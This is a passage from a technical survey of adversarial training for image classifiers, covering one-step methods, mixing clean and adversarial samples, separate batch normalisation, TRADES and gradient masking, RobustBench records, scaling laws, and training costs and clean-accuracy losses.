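Fixes that work on CIFAR-10 also may not work on other data. Teymourian and colleagues tested two established one-step methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and both had under 2% robust accuracy. Their own method, which shortens the attack step when the loss surface becomes too curved, had 35.5%. It also draws each pixel's step size at random. Leaving this out only lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 45.4%, whereas removing the adjustment for curvature lowered it to 17.2%. This is some evidence for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that step length matters more than variety.

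Anyone using one-step training should therefore run a multi-step attack on held-out samples throughout training and keep the weights that perform best against it. This also helps with PGD training, where robust accuracy can decline late in training, though *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that the decline is gradual. The attack must be strong enough to reveal a collapse, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse in Pan's experiment. Ten steps are usually enough, but one of Pan's runs still had high accuracy under a ten-step attack on held-out samples after it had lost its robustness on the test set.

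## How many clean samples to keep

Goodfellow's and Kurakin's recipes keep clean samples in every batch, whereas Mądry's trains on adversarial samples alone. People often credit the mixture for the strength of the defence, and *Adversarial Logit Pairing* reports that the mixture worked better on ImageNet than adversarial samples alone.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested this and found the opposite. They trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a budget of 16 pixel steps. The training attack and the white-box test attack both used PGD towards a random class, with 30 steps in training and 2,000 in the test. They started with equal weight on clean and adversarial samples, then kept the adversarial samples and removed a growing share of the clean ones. Robust accuracy was 20.9% with the even mix, considerably higher with some of the clean samples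 removed, and 39.2% with all of them removed.

Adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the clean and adversarial outputs, raised the accuracy of the network trained on an even mix only to 23.0%. With or without the penalty, the networks trained on a mix kept losing accuracy as the test attack took more steps, while the accuracy of the network trained only on adversarial samples levelled off. Testing with a short attack would therefore have overstated the robustness of the mixed networks.

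Mixed training also depended much more on a strong training attack. These are the robust accuracies under the 2,000-step attack:

| Training samples | 30 training steps | 10 training steps | 5 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 39.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Even mix | 20.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Even mix with logit pairing | 23.0% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Even mix with separate normalisation | 38.3% | 32.8% | 31.2% |

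The third row helps to explain why adversarial logit pairing failed when Engstrom and colleagues attacked it. Its developers had trained with a ten-step attack. When Xie and Yuille copied the original settings, their network had 38.1% accuracy under a ten-step attack and 2.1% under 2,000 steps. They changed the settings one at a time, and only the number of attack steps used in training made much difference. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, likewise concluded that adversarial logit pairing may give some robustness, but much less than its developers had claimed. Two related methods that need less computation only made adversarial samples harder to find with gradient-based attacks.

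### The clean share in the linear example

The linear example from the previous sections shows one way in which clean samples can weaken the defence. It has one strong input of 0.3 and fifty weak inputs of 0.03, and the attacker can shift each by 0.1. Let $\alpha$ be the clean share of the loss (written $\beta$ in the previous section), and take the simplest possible loss, $-s(x)$, which falls steadily as the score rises. The attack subtracts $0.1\lVert w\rVert_1$ from the score, so the mixed loss is

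$$\alpha\,\big(-s(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\big(-s(x)+0.1\lVert w\rVert_1\big)=-s(x)+(1-\alpha)\times0.1\,\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

This is exactly the loss for training on adversarial samples alone with a budget of $(1-\alpha)\times0.1$. Training with a clean share of one half therefore prepares the model for an attacker with half the real budget.

A weak weight grows if its input's clean value, 0.03, exceeds the effective budget, $(1-\alpha)\times0.1$, which happens when $\alpha>0.7$. Below 0.7, the weak weights fall to zero. Above it, they grow for as long as training continues, because the gradient of a linear loss doesn't depend on the score. They therefore need a separate cap. If the cap lets the weak weights return to 0.2 while the strong weight is 2, the attacked score is −0.3 again, so the defence has not helped.

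Under the logistic loss, where the lower-scoring version pulls harder, the growth stops by itself. As the weak weights rise, the clean score rises and the attacked score falls, until the adversarial sample's pull balances the clean one's. If the strong weight stays at 2, the weak weights settle as follows:

| Clean share | Effective budget (linear loss) | Each weak weight (logistic loss) | Clean score (logistic loss) | Attacked score (logistic loss) |
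|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.82 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.35 | −1.35 |

The weak inputs now return gradually, starting at a clean share of about 0.73 instead of 0.7. The attacked score stays positive up to a clean share of about 0.79. The threshold also depends on the strong weight. If that weight were 10, the attacked sample would score much lower than the clean one even without the weak inputs, and the weak inputs would not return until the clean share reached 0.85.

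An even mix does no harm here because the weak inputs are so weak, but real data contain signals of many strengths. Under the linear loss, an even mix would keep every input with a clean value between 0.05 and 0.1, although an attacker with the full budget can reverse all of them. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves a related result for a simple model in which hard examples have a signal smaller than the budget. Having more hard examples in the training set raises clean accuracy on such examples but lowers robust accuracy.

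This cannot fully explain Xie and Yuille's result, because the model in the last row of their table was trained on the same even mix and kept almost all the robustness.

### Batch normalisation and the two kinds of sample

Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the batch's average and spread, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. During training it keeps running averages of the batch average and spread, which the network uses at test time. They proposed that clean and adversarial samples come from two different distributions, so statistics pooled over a batch containing both describe neither well.

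Their remedy was to give each kind of sample its own batch normalisation and share all the other weights. They took this design from AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) developed in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* to improve accuracy on ordinary images by using adversarial samples as additional training data. AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of one large ImageNet network by 0.7 points. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes the procedure, in which the attack runs through the adversarial normalisation layers and each kind of sample then trains through its own.

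With separate normalisation for clean and adversarial samples, the even mix reached 38.3% robust accuracy, within a percentage point of training on adversarial samples alone. Group normalisation reached 39.0%. It computes its statistics within each image, so it never pools clean and adversarial samples. Xie and Yuille also found that an even mix with ordinary batch normalisation still performed well when perturbations were limited to 8 pixel steps, and they cited similar findings for small datasets. They suggested the clean and adversarial distributions are closer together in these cases.

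Later experiments support separate normalisation but not the explanation given for it. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on an even mix of clean and adversarial samples, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. When the two kinds of sample shared normalisation statistics but had separate scales and offsets, robust accuracy was over 34%, matching fully separate normalisation. When they also shared scales and offsets, it fell to almost zero, even with group normalisation.

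This contradicts Xie and Yuille's 39.0% for group normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack, since they used an untargeted one and Xie and Yuille used a targeted one. The networks and budgets also differed, but if Rebuffi and colleagues are right, the targeted test did not reveal a failure of the defence.

In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Chenshuang Zhang, Chaoning Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 networks on an even mix of clean and adversarial samples at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested them with ten-step PGD and AutoAttack. The last three rows give results for the adversarial branch.

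| What clean and adversarial samples have separately | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Statistics only | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |
| Scales and offsets only | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| Both | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |

Under ten-step PGD, the ordinary mixed network looks about as robust as the others and is more accurate on clean samples, but AutoAttack breaks it almost completely. This is gradient masking, so mixed training can fail even with a small dataset and a modest budget. At this budget, either separate statistics or separate scales and offsets prevent most of the failure. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.43% with separate scales and offsets alone and 10.64% with separate statistics alone.

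Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues also found that random noise shifted a network's statistics about as much as an attack of the same size, but did far less damage. Normalising adversarial samples with statistics from clean ones during training made little difference to robustness. They conclude that handling clean and adversarial samples are two conflicting tasks, and that the network needs some separate weights for each. Their results fit this view better than the idea that the samples come from two distant distributions.

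### Choosing a branch

Separate normalisation requires choosing a branch at test time without knowing whether someone has altered the input. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille's clean branch had 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly more than an ordinary network's 78.9%. Their adversarial branch had 38.3% robust accuracy but only 64.4% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the clean branch in Chenshuang Zhang's experiment had 94.91% clean accuracy but 0.10% accuracy under AutoAttack. A detector could pick the branch, but a white-box attacker would then try to fool the detector too.

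A defender who expects attacks therefore has to send every input through the adversarial branch. In that case, Xie and Yuille gained little by keeping the clean samples. A network trained on adversarial samples alone had 62.3% clean accuracy and 39.2% robust accuracy, so including clean samples raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

Rebuffi and colleagues made the switch much smaller. They used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them together with an extra learned vector called the classification token. They trained one token for clean samples and another for adversarial samples, and shared the rest of the 86 million weights.

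| ImageNet training, budget 4/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial samples only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Even mix, all weights shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Even mix, two tokens: clean token in use | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Even mix, two tokens: adversarial token in use | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Changing 768 numbers thus turns one kind of classifier into the other. The defender can also average the tokens in any proportion to get a single network with clean and robust accuracy in between. The defender then doesn't have to guess whether an input is clean, but still has to trade one kind of accuracy for the other. At the robust end of this range, the network was 0.8 points more accurate on clean samples than one trained on adversarial samples alone, but 6.3 points less robust.

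*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes the batch normalisation layers altogether. Its method, NoFrost, trains on an even mix of clean and adversarial samples, using a type of ResNet that rescales its weights instead of its activations. On ImageNet, at a budget of 8 pixel steps, the NoFrost ResNet-50 had 74.06% clean accuracy, compared with 59.28% for an even mix with batch normalisation. The gain in robustness was smaller, with 9.36% accuracy under a shortened AutoAttack compared with 6.23%. The main comparison has no network trained only on full-strength adversarial samples, so it does not show whether NoFrost is better than leaving the clean samples out. Rebuffi and colleagues note that removing batch normalisation makes networks less robust to stronger attacks.

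A third approach uses separate normalisation only during training. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) discard the clean branch after training and send every input through the adversarial one. To carry over what the clean branch has learned, they add a penalty that pulls the adversarial sample's internal representation towards the clean one. The penalty treats the clean representation as fixed. Otherwise, training could also reduce the penalty by making the clean representation worse, and pulling the clean representation in this way conflicted with learning to classify.

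On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the full method had 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.77% and 42.42% for ordinary adversarial training. Removing the normalisation split and the fixed target from a simpler version lowered clean accuracy from 85.51% to 82.93% and robust accuracy from 49.30% to 46.50%. These gains are larger than those Xie and Yuille got from separate normalisation alone, and the deployed network needs no switch. But the method relies on batch normalisation, and Waseda and colleagues leave extending it to transformers for future work.

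### TRADES

All the methods so far train the network to give the correct class for adversarial samples. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Hongyang Zhang, Eric Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, which trains the network to give the correct class only for clean samples, and penalises it if a perturbation within the budget changes its answer.

The method starts from a simple count. A sample can fail under attack in two ways: the model already misclassifies the clean sample, or it classifies the clean sample correctly but some permitted change alters the answer. No sample fails in both ways, so

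$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}},$$

where $\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}$ is the error rate under attack, $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ is the error rate on clean samples, and the boundary error $\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of correctly classified samples that lie within the budget of a different answer.

These are counts, so they have no useful gradient, and TRADES replaces each with a smooth loss. For $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ the usual classification loss will do. For $\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$, suppose there are two classes and the sign of a score $s$ decides between them. If the answer at $x'$ differs from the answer at $x$, then $s(x)s(x')\le0$. Take any decreasing function $\phi$ with $\phi(0)\ge1$, and any $\lambda>0$. Whenever the answer changes, $\phi(s(x)s(x')/\lambda)$ is at least 1, so

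$$\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}\le\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(s(x)s(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

Lowering the right-hand side therefore lowers a ceiling on the boundary error. With many classes, the usual form of the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

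where $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The weight $1/\lambda$ does the job that the clean share does in mixed training. The penalty does not involve the correct class, so one can also compute it on unlabelled data.

Training uses PGD to find the perturbation that changes the output most. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean sample, so TRADES adds a tiny amount of random noise before starting the attack. Adversarial logit pairing has a similar penalty, but the penalty measures the difference between raw scores, and the attack maximises the classification loss instead of the penalty.

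An artificial example shows why the penalty weight matters. Suppose inputs lie on a line and the correct class alternates every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the pattern makes no errors on clean samples, but an attacker can always push an input into the next interval, so its error rate under attack is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. A very small weight favours the first classifier, and a very large one favours the second.

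Hongyang Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the weight on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using 20 PGD steps and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Penalty weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

A larger network with a weight of 6 had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry's network. Part of the lead in robust accuracy disappears under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Waseda and colleagues compared the two training methods on the same larger architecture, and TRADES had 51.75% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while ordinary adversarial training had 46.26%.

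The TRADES penalty can also make ordinary mixed training much more robust. Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues added a KL penalty to training on an even mix of clean and adversarial samples, with shared normalisation and a budget of 16/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, slightly higher than with separate normalisation. Clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%, but this was still above the 61.84% of the adversarial branch in the separately normalised network.

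### When TRADES masks gradients

TRADES can remove false robustness, but it sometimes produces it too. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports training runs on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, that differed only in random seed. One normal run had 24.41% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Most of that difference came from the Square Attack, a component of AutoAttack that searches at random and uses no gradients. An attack that uses less information about the model should not do so much better than PGD, so PGD must have been following misleading gradients.

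The failure depended heavily on the settings. Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each and counted a run as masked if PGD accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points:

| Penalty weight | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also removed the problem at a weight of 3, but not at a weight of 1. The original TRADES paper recommended weights between 1 and 10, but the low end of that range is the least reliable here, at least with 100 classes.

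One warning sign during training is that accuracy on adversarial samples suddenly approaches or exceeds accuracy on clean ones. Another is a rise in a measure of how far the attack is from a local maximum of the loss. Some runs recovered on their own. Li and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the training inputs when the distance measure passes a threshold, to avoid restarting training.

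### Choosing the mix

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs, which is the reason to keep some clean samples. *VanillaBench* (2026) confirms this drop for networks of the same architecture. An even split of clean and adversarial samples remains common, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses one for its small experimental models. But there is little evidence that this split is best.

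Rebuffi and colleagues tried shares of clean samples from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, on their two-token transformer. Only shares up to 0.4 were worth considering, because above that both clean accuracy with the clean token and robust accuracy with the adversarial token fell. At 0.4, these were 83.76% and 52.19%. Against a stronger combination of attacks, robust accuracy at 0.4 was 49.55%, still below the 54.15% from training on adversarial samples alone.

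Waseda and colleagues adjust the share automatically during training. In each pass through the data, the weight on the adversarial loss equals the clean accuracy from the previous pass, and the clean loss gets the remainder. As clean accuracy rises, training shifts towards adversarial samples. With ResNet-18, this method did about as well as the best fixed weights, and with a larger network it gave higher robust accuracy than any of the five fixed settings they tried.

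*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) reports a very different ratio. Its small language model did best with 80% clean and 20% adversarial data, and performance collapsed when the adversarial share grew further. However, the adversarial samples were text passages from an existing test, not computed from the model's gradients. The result therefore concerns learning a particular kind of difficult question, and is little evidence of robustness to a white-box attacker who adapts to the trained model.

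Training on adversarial samples alone with a smaller budget can also recover clean accuracy, and in the linear example it has exactly the same effect as adding clean samples. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several budgets and tested them all with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Training at 8/255 gave 84.07% clean and 43.10% robust accuracy. Training at 4/255 gave 88.51% and 36.57%, and training at 2/255 gave 91.11% and 28.68%.

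These figures are close to those for TRADES with low penalty weights, although TRADES does somewhat better in the middle of the range. But Li and colleagues found masking at low weights. Hou and Liu's own TRADES network with a weight of 0.2 had 3.31% robust accuracy, compared with 37.71% for the same weight in the original paper. Using a smaller training budget seems the safer way to make the same trade-off.

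Hou and Liu also built a single network that takes the expected budget as an additional input. It had 93.85% clean accuracy with the input set for no attack and 45.16% robust accuracy with it set for 8/255. Someone still has to choose the setting, so the network has the same difficulty as separate branches.

The choice need not be the same for every sample. *Robust Alignment* (2026) found that weakening the perturbations of samples near the decision boundary improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, whereas weakening them for the other samples did serious harm. Keeping a uniform share of clean samples weakens training on both groups.

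Defenders who expect white-box attacks should therefore start with no clean samples and the full training budget. If clean accuracy is too low, they should first try a smaller training budget, or TRADES with a weight of about 6 and batches of at least 256. A mixed loss needs either separate scales and offsets or a penalty on changed outputs, and in both cases a clean share of at most about 0.4. With any method, they should test the branch they will deploy, using untargeted attacks and at least one attack that uses no gradients.

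## What adversarial training gains and costs

Most comparisons of adversarially trained models use RobustBench, a public ranking by accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Mądry's adversarially trained model has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The model now at the top of the list has 93.68% and 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with the help of 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). An attack counts as successful in this ranking if it causes any wrong answer, so robustness to targeted attacks should be higher.

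The RobustBench ranking is little help in comparing adversarial training with input-side defences, because most of those are not eligible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who run it, accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop. They argue that other defences often just make gradient-based attacks harder. They may well be right, but because of these rules the ranking mostly compares adversarially trained models with one another.

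### The latest records

*VanillaBench*, a July 2026 study of the models on RobustBench, ranks a different model first, with 75.28% robust accuracy. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) made that model by adding to Bartoldson's finished network an operation that removes small deviations of internal features from their average. RobustBench also lists 75.28%, but gives 73.10% as the best known figure. The lower figure comes from AutoAttack's two PGD-type attacks, using BPDA to get past the added operation.

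At 73.10%, the model is slightly less robust than the network without the addition. The other two records that Amini and colleagues announced also fell below the original networks' results under the stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original network, and on ImageNet it fell from 62.12% to 58.92%, compared with 59.56%. The added operation probably masked gradients without making the networks more robust.

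No model on RobustBench is more recent than 2024. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Their robust accuracy is 1.3 points above Bartoldson's, although they compared their model only with an older record of 71.07%.

On ImageNet, the best model in RobustBench's table has 59.68% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.62% clean accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) use a method called AdvXL to train very large vision transformers on web images. Their largest model scores higher on both measures, with 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy, but RobustBench does not list it.

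### Where the gains came from

The following CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench help separate the causes. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the network's depth and the second is its width.

| Year | Network | Images added to the training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry) | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2022 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 85.32% | 58.04% |
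| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson) | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first two rows have the same architecture and no added images, so the 14-point difference between them, almost half of the total rise since Mądry's model, must come from better training methods. The basic method has not improved by itself. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary ten-step PGD and got 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding their own method of rescaling the network's activations raised this to 47.28%.

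One of the better methods is to stop training earlier. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further training keeps lowering the loss on adversarial versions of the training images but raises it on adversarial versions of the test images, which is called *robust overfitting*. In one experiment with a Euclidean budget of 128/255, using an earlier version of the weights cut the error under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original PGD method did as well as the newer methods of the time. RobustBench lists their model at 53.42% accuracy under attack, slightly above the original TRADES model's 53.08%, though their network was also wider.

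Robust accuracy can start to decline early. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at the 100th pass through the data, and then fell for the rest of training.

More images also reduce overfitting, because the network is less able to memorise each one. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. In the table, training the same network with additional real images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy by almost 6 points. The later models use a generative model to make new images of the ten classes, which RobustBench does not count as extra data.

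Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer with different shares of generated images. With CIFAR-10 images alone, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Using only generated images gave nearly the same results, at 94.41% and 73.56%. They kept the final weights in all their experiments, without early stopping, so some of this gain probably comes from preventing overfitting.

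Larger networks improve robust accuracy most when there is enough data to train them. RobustBench lists three networks from one 2021 paper, all trained with 100 million generated images. A small ResNet had 58.50% robust accuracy, a WideResNet-28-10 had 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 had 66.10%. In a 2020 paper, without added images, a WideResNet-34-20 had 56.82% and the much deeper WideResNet-70-16 had only 57.14%.

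Wu and colleagues got better results with a larger model and with longer training. Their smaller transformer scored 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the data and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger one scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes and 74.97% after 10,000.

### The scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far this could continue. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

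$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. With one of the best generators $E$ was 0.56, and the fit gives 0.48 for perfect images.

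For a fixed amount of computation, the formula gives the best split between a larger network and more images. With good images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computation should be used for a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. With poor images, more of the increase should go into the network.

The formula also implied that the previous record holder, a network with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it had 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The smaller network also takes less computation to run.

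When converted to accuracy, the curve flattens out near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their record model took a little over $10^{21}$. The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, because it extrapolates across nine powers of ten using a formula fitted only to WideResNets. But it would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude for scale alone to be a practical solution.

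Their explanation for the ceiling is that some attacks within the budget change what the image shows. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network, and on average they classified about 64% correctly. If people also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using answers from the three people and GPT-4, the team counted 727 images as invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

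The match between the two figures is weak evidence for the exact ceiling, because the sample of people was tiny and the attack had targeted the network's weaknesses instead of theirs. The invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark, because a classifier should not get a lower score for correctly detecting that an altered image of a horse no longer looks like one.

### What training costs

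Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to get the gradient, so $k$ steps add about $k$ forward and $k$ backward passes to every update. Bartoldson and colleagues count compute more finely, in units of one forward pass. An ordinary update takes about 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, which computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. An attack step takes only 2 because it does not need the weight gradients. An update on adversarial samples alone therefore takes $2k+3$ units.

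| Training method | Forward passes per update | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 |
| FGSM | 5 | 1.7 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 17 | 5.7 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 23 | 7.7 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 27 | 9 |

TRADES takes more compute because it also processes the clean samples. If an implementation computes the weight gradients during the attack and then discards them, each attack step takes 3 units of compute, and training with seven-step PGD takes 8 times as much compute as ordinary training.

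*Free adversarial training* avoids a separate attack by using each backward pass to compute both the gradient for updating the weights and the gradient for moving the perturbation. As Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) describe it in *Defense That Attacks*, training uses the same batch several times in a row. Each repetition takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, and trainers compensate for the repetitions by making fewer passes through the data. On RobustBench, the free model has 41.47% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for Mądry's model with the same architecture.

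The fast method of Wong and colleagues, which uses one-step training with a random start, reaches 43.21% robust accuracy on the same list with a much smaller network. It does less well on ImageNet, where their ResNet-50 reaches 55.62% clean and 26.24% robust accuracy, compared with 64.02% and 34.96% for the best ResNet-50 in the table.

Newer one-step methods have almost closed the gap on small images. Pan's reset method did so on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.46 points above the strongest previously published one-step method. Larger perturbation budgets are harder. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the one-step method N-FGSM with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM reached 22.68% accuracy at 8/255 and 10.30% at 16/255, compared with 23.78% and 10.93% for PGD. At 32/255, N-FGSM collapsed to 0%, while PGD kept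 4.13%. A modified one-step method avoided the collapse and reached 3.46%.

The record models need so much computation mainly because of their size and the number of images. At the training speed that Wu and colleagues report, and counting 50,000 images as one pass, their best CIFAR-10 model took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors. AdvXL saves computation by processing most of its images at 84 by 84 pixels, about a seventh of the usual number of pixels, and by using only two or three attack steps. It still went through 5.12 billion images at that size.

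Adversarial training requires extra computation only before deployment. The finished model classifies an input in a single forward pass, like an ordinary model of the same size.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the robust model's clean accuracy but not the accuracy that ordinary training would have achieved. *VanillaBench* compares 186 robust models with ordinarily trained ones, including one of the same architecture where possible. For about half of the 186, the exact architecture had no published result, so the comparison uses a related network.

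| Data and budget | Robust models | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

A mistake appears to have inflated the 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100. *VanillaBench* puts the top CIFAR-100 model, at 75.13%, 20.21 points below its stand-in network, so the stand-in must have 95.34% clean accuracy. That is the same stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A comparable network reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The exact matches, with an average loss of 14.0 points, are therefore a better guide.

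A direct test agrees with the ImageNet figure. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports clean accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% for three transformers after ordinary training. RobustBench lists the robust versions at 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%, a loss of about 8 to 9 points each.

These averages include many older models. Bartoldson's network has only 1.1 points less clean accuracy than the ordinary network on RobustBench, but this understates the loss from adversarial training, because Bartoldson's network trained on 300 million extra images that the ordinary network did not have. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* has 99.50% clean accuracy, 5.8 points more than Bartoldson's.

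Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary model fails on every attacked input, while the robust model loses $g$ points on clean inputs and has robust accuracy $r$. The robust model makes fewer errors overall if the share of attacked inputs exceeds

$$p=\frac{g}{g+r}.$$

With the average CIFAR-10 figures from *VanillaBench*, $g=7.6$ and $r=53.4$, the threshold is about 12%. For ImageNet it is about 15%. Few systems are attacked that often, so a defender usually needs another reason to accept the loss, such as attacks that do far more damage than ordinary mistakes.

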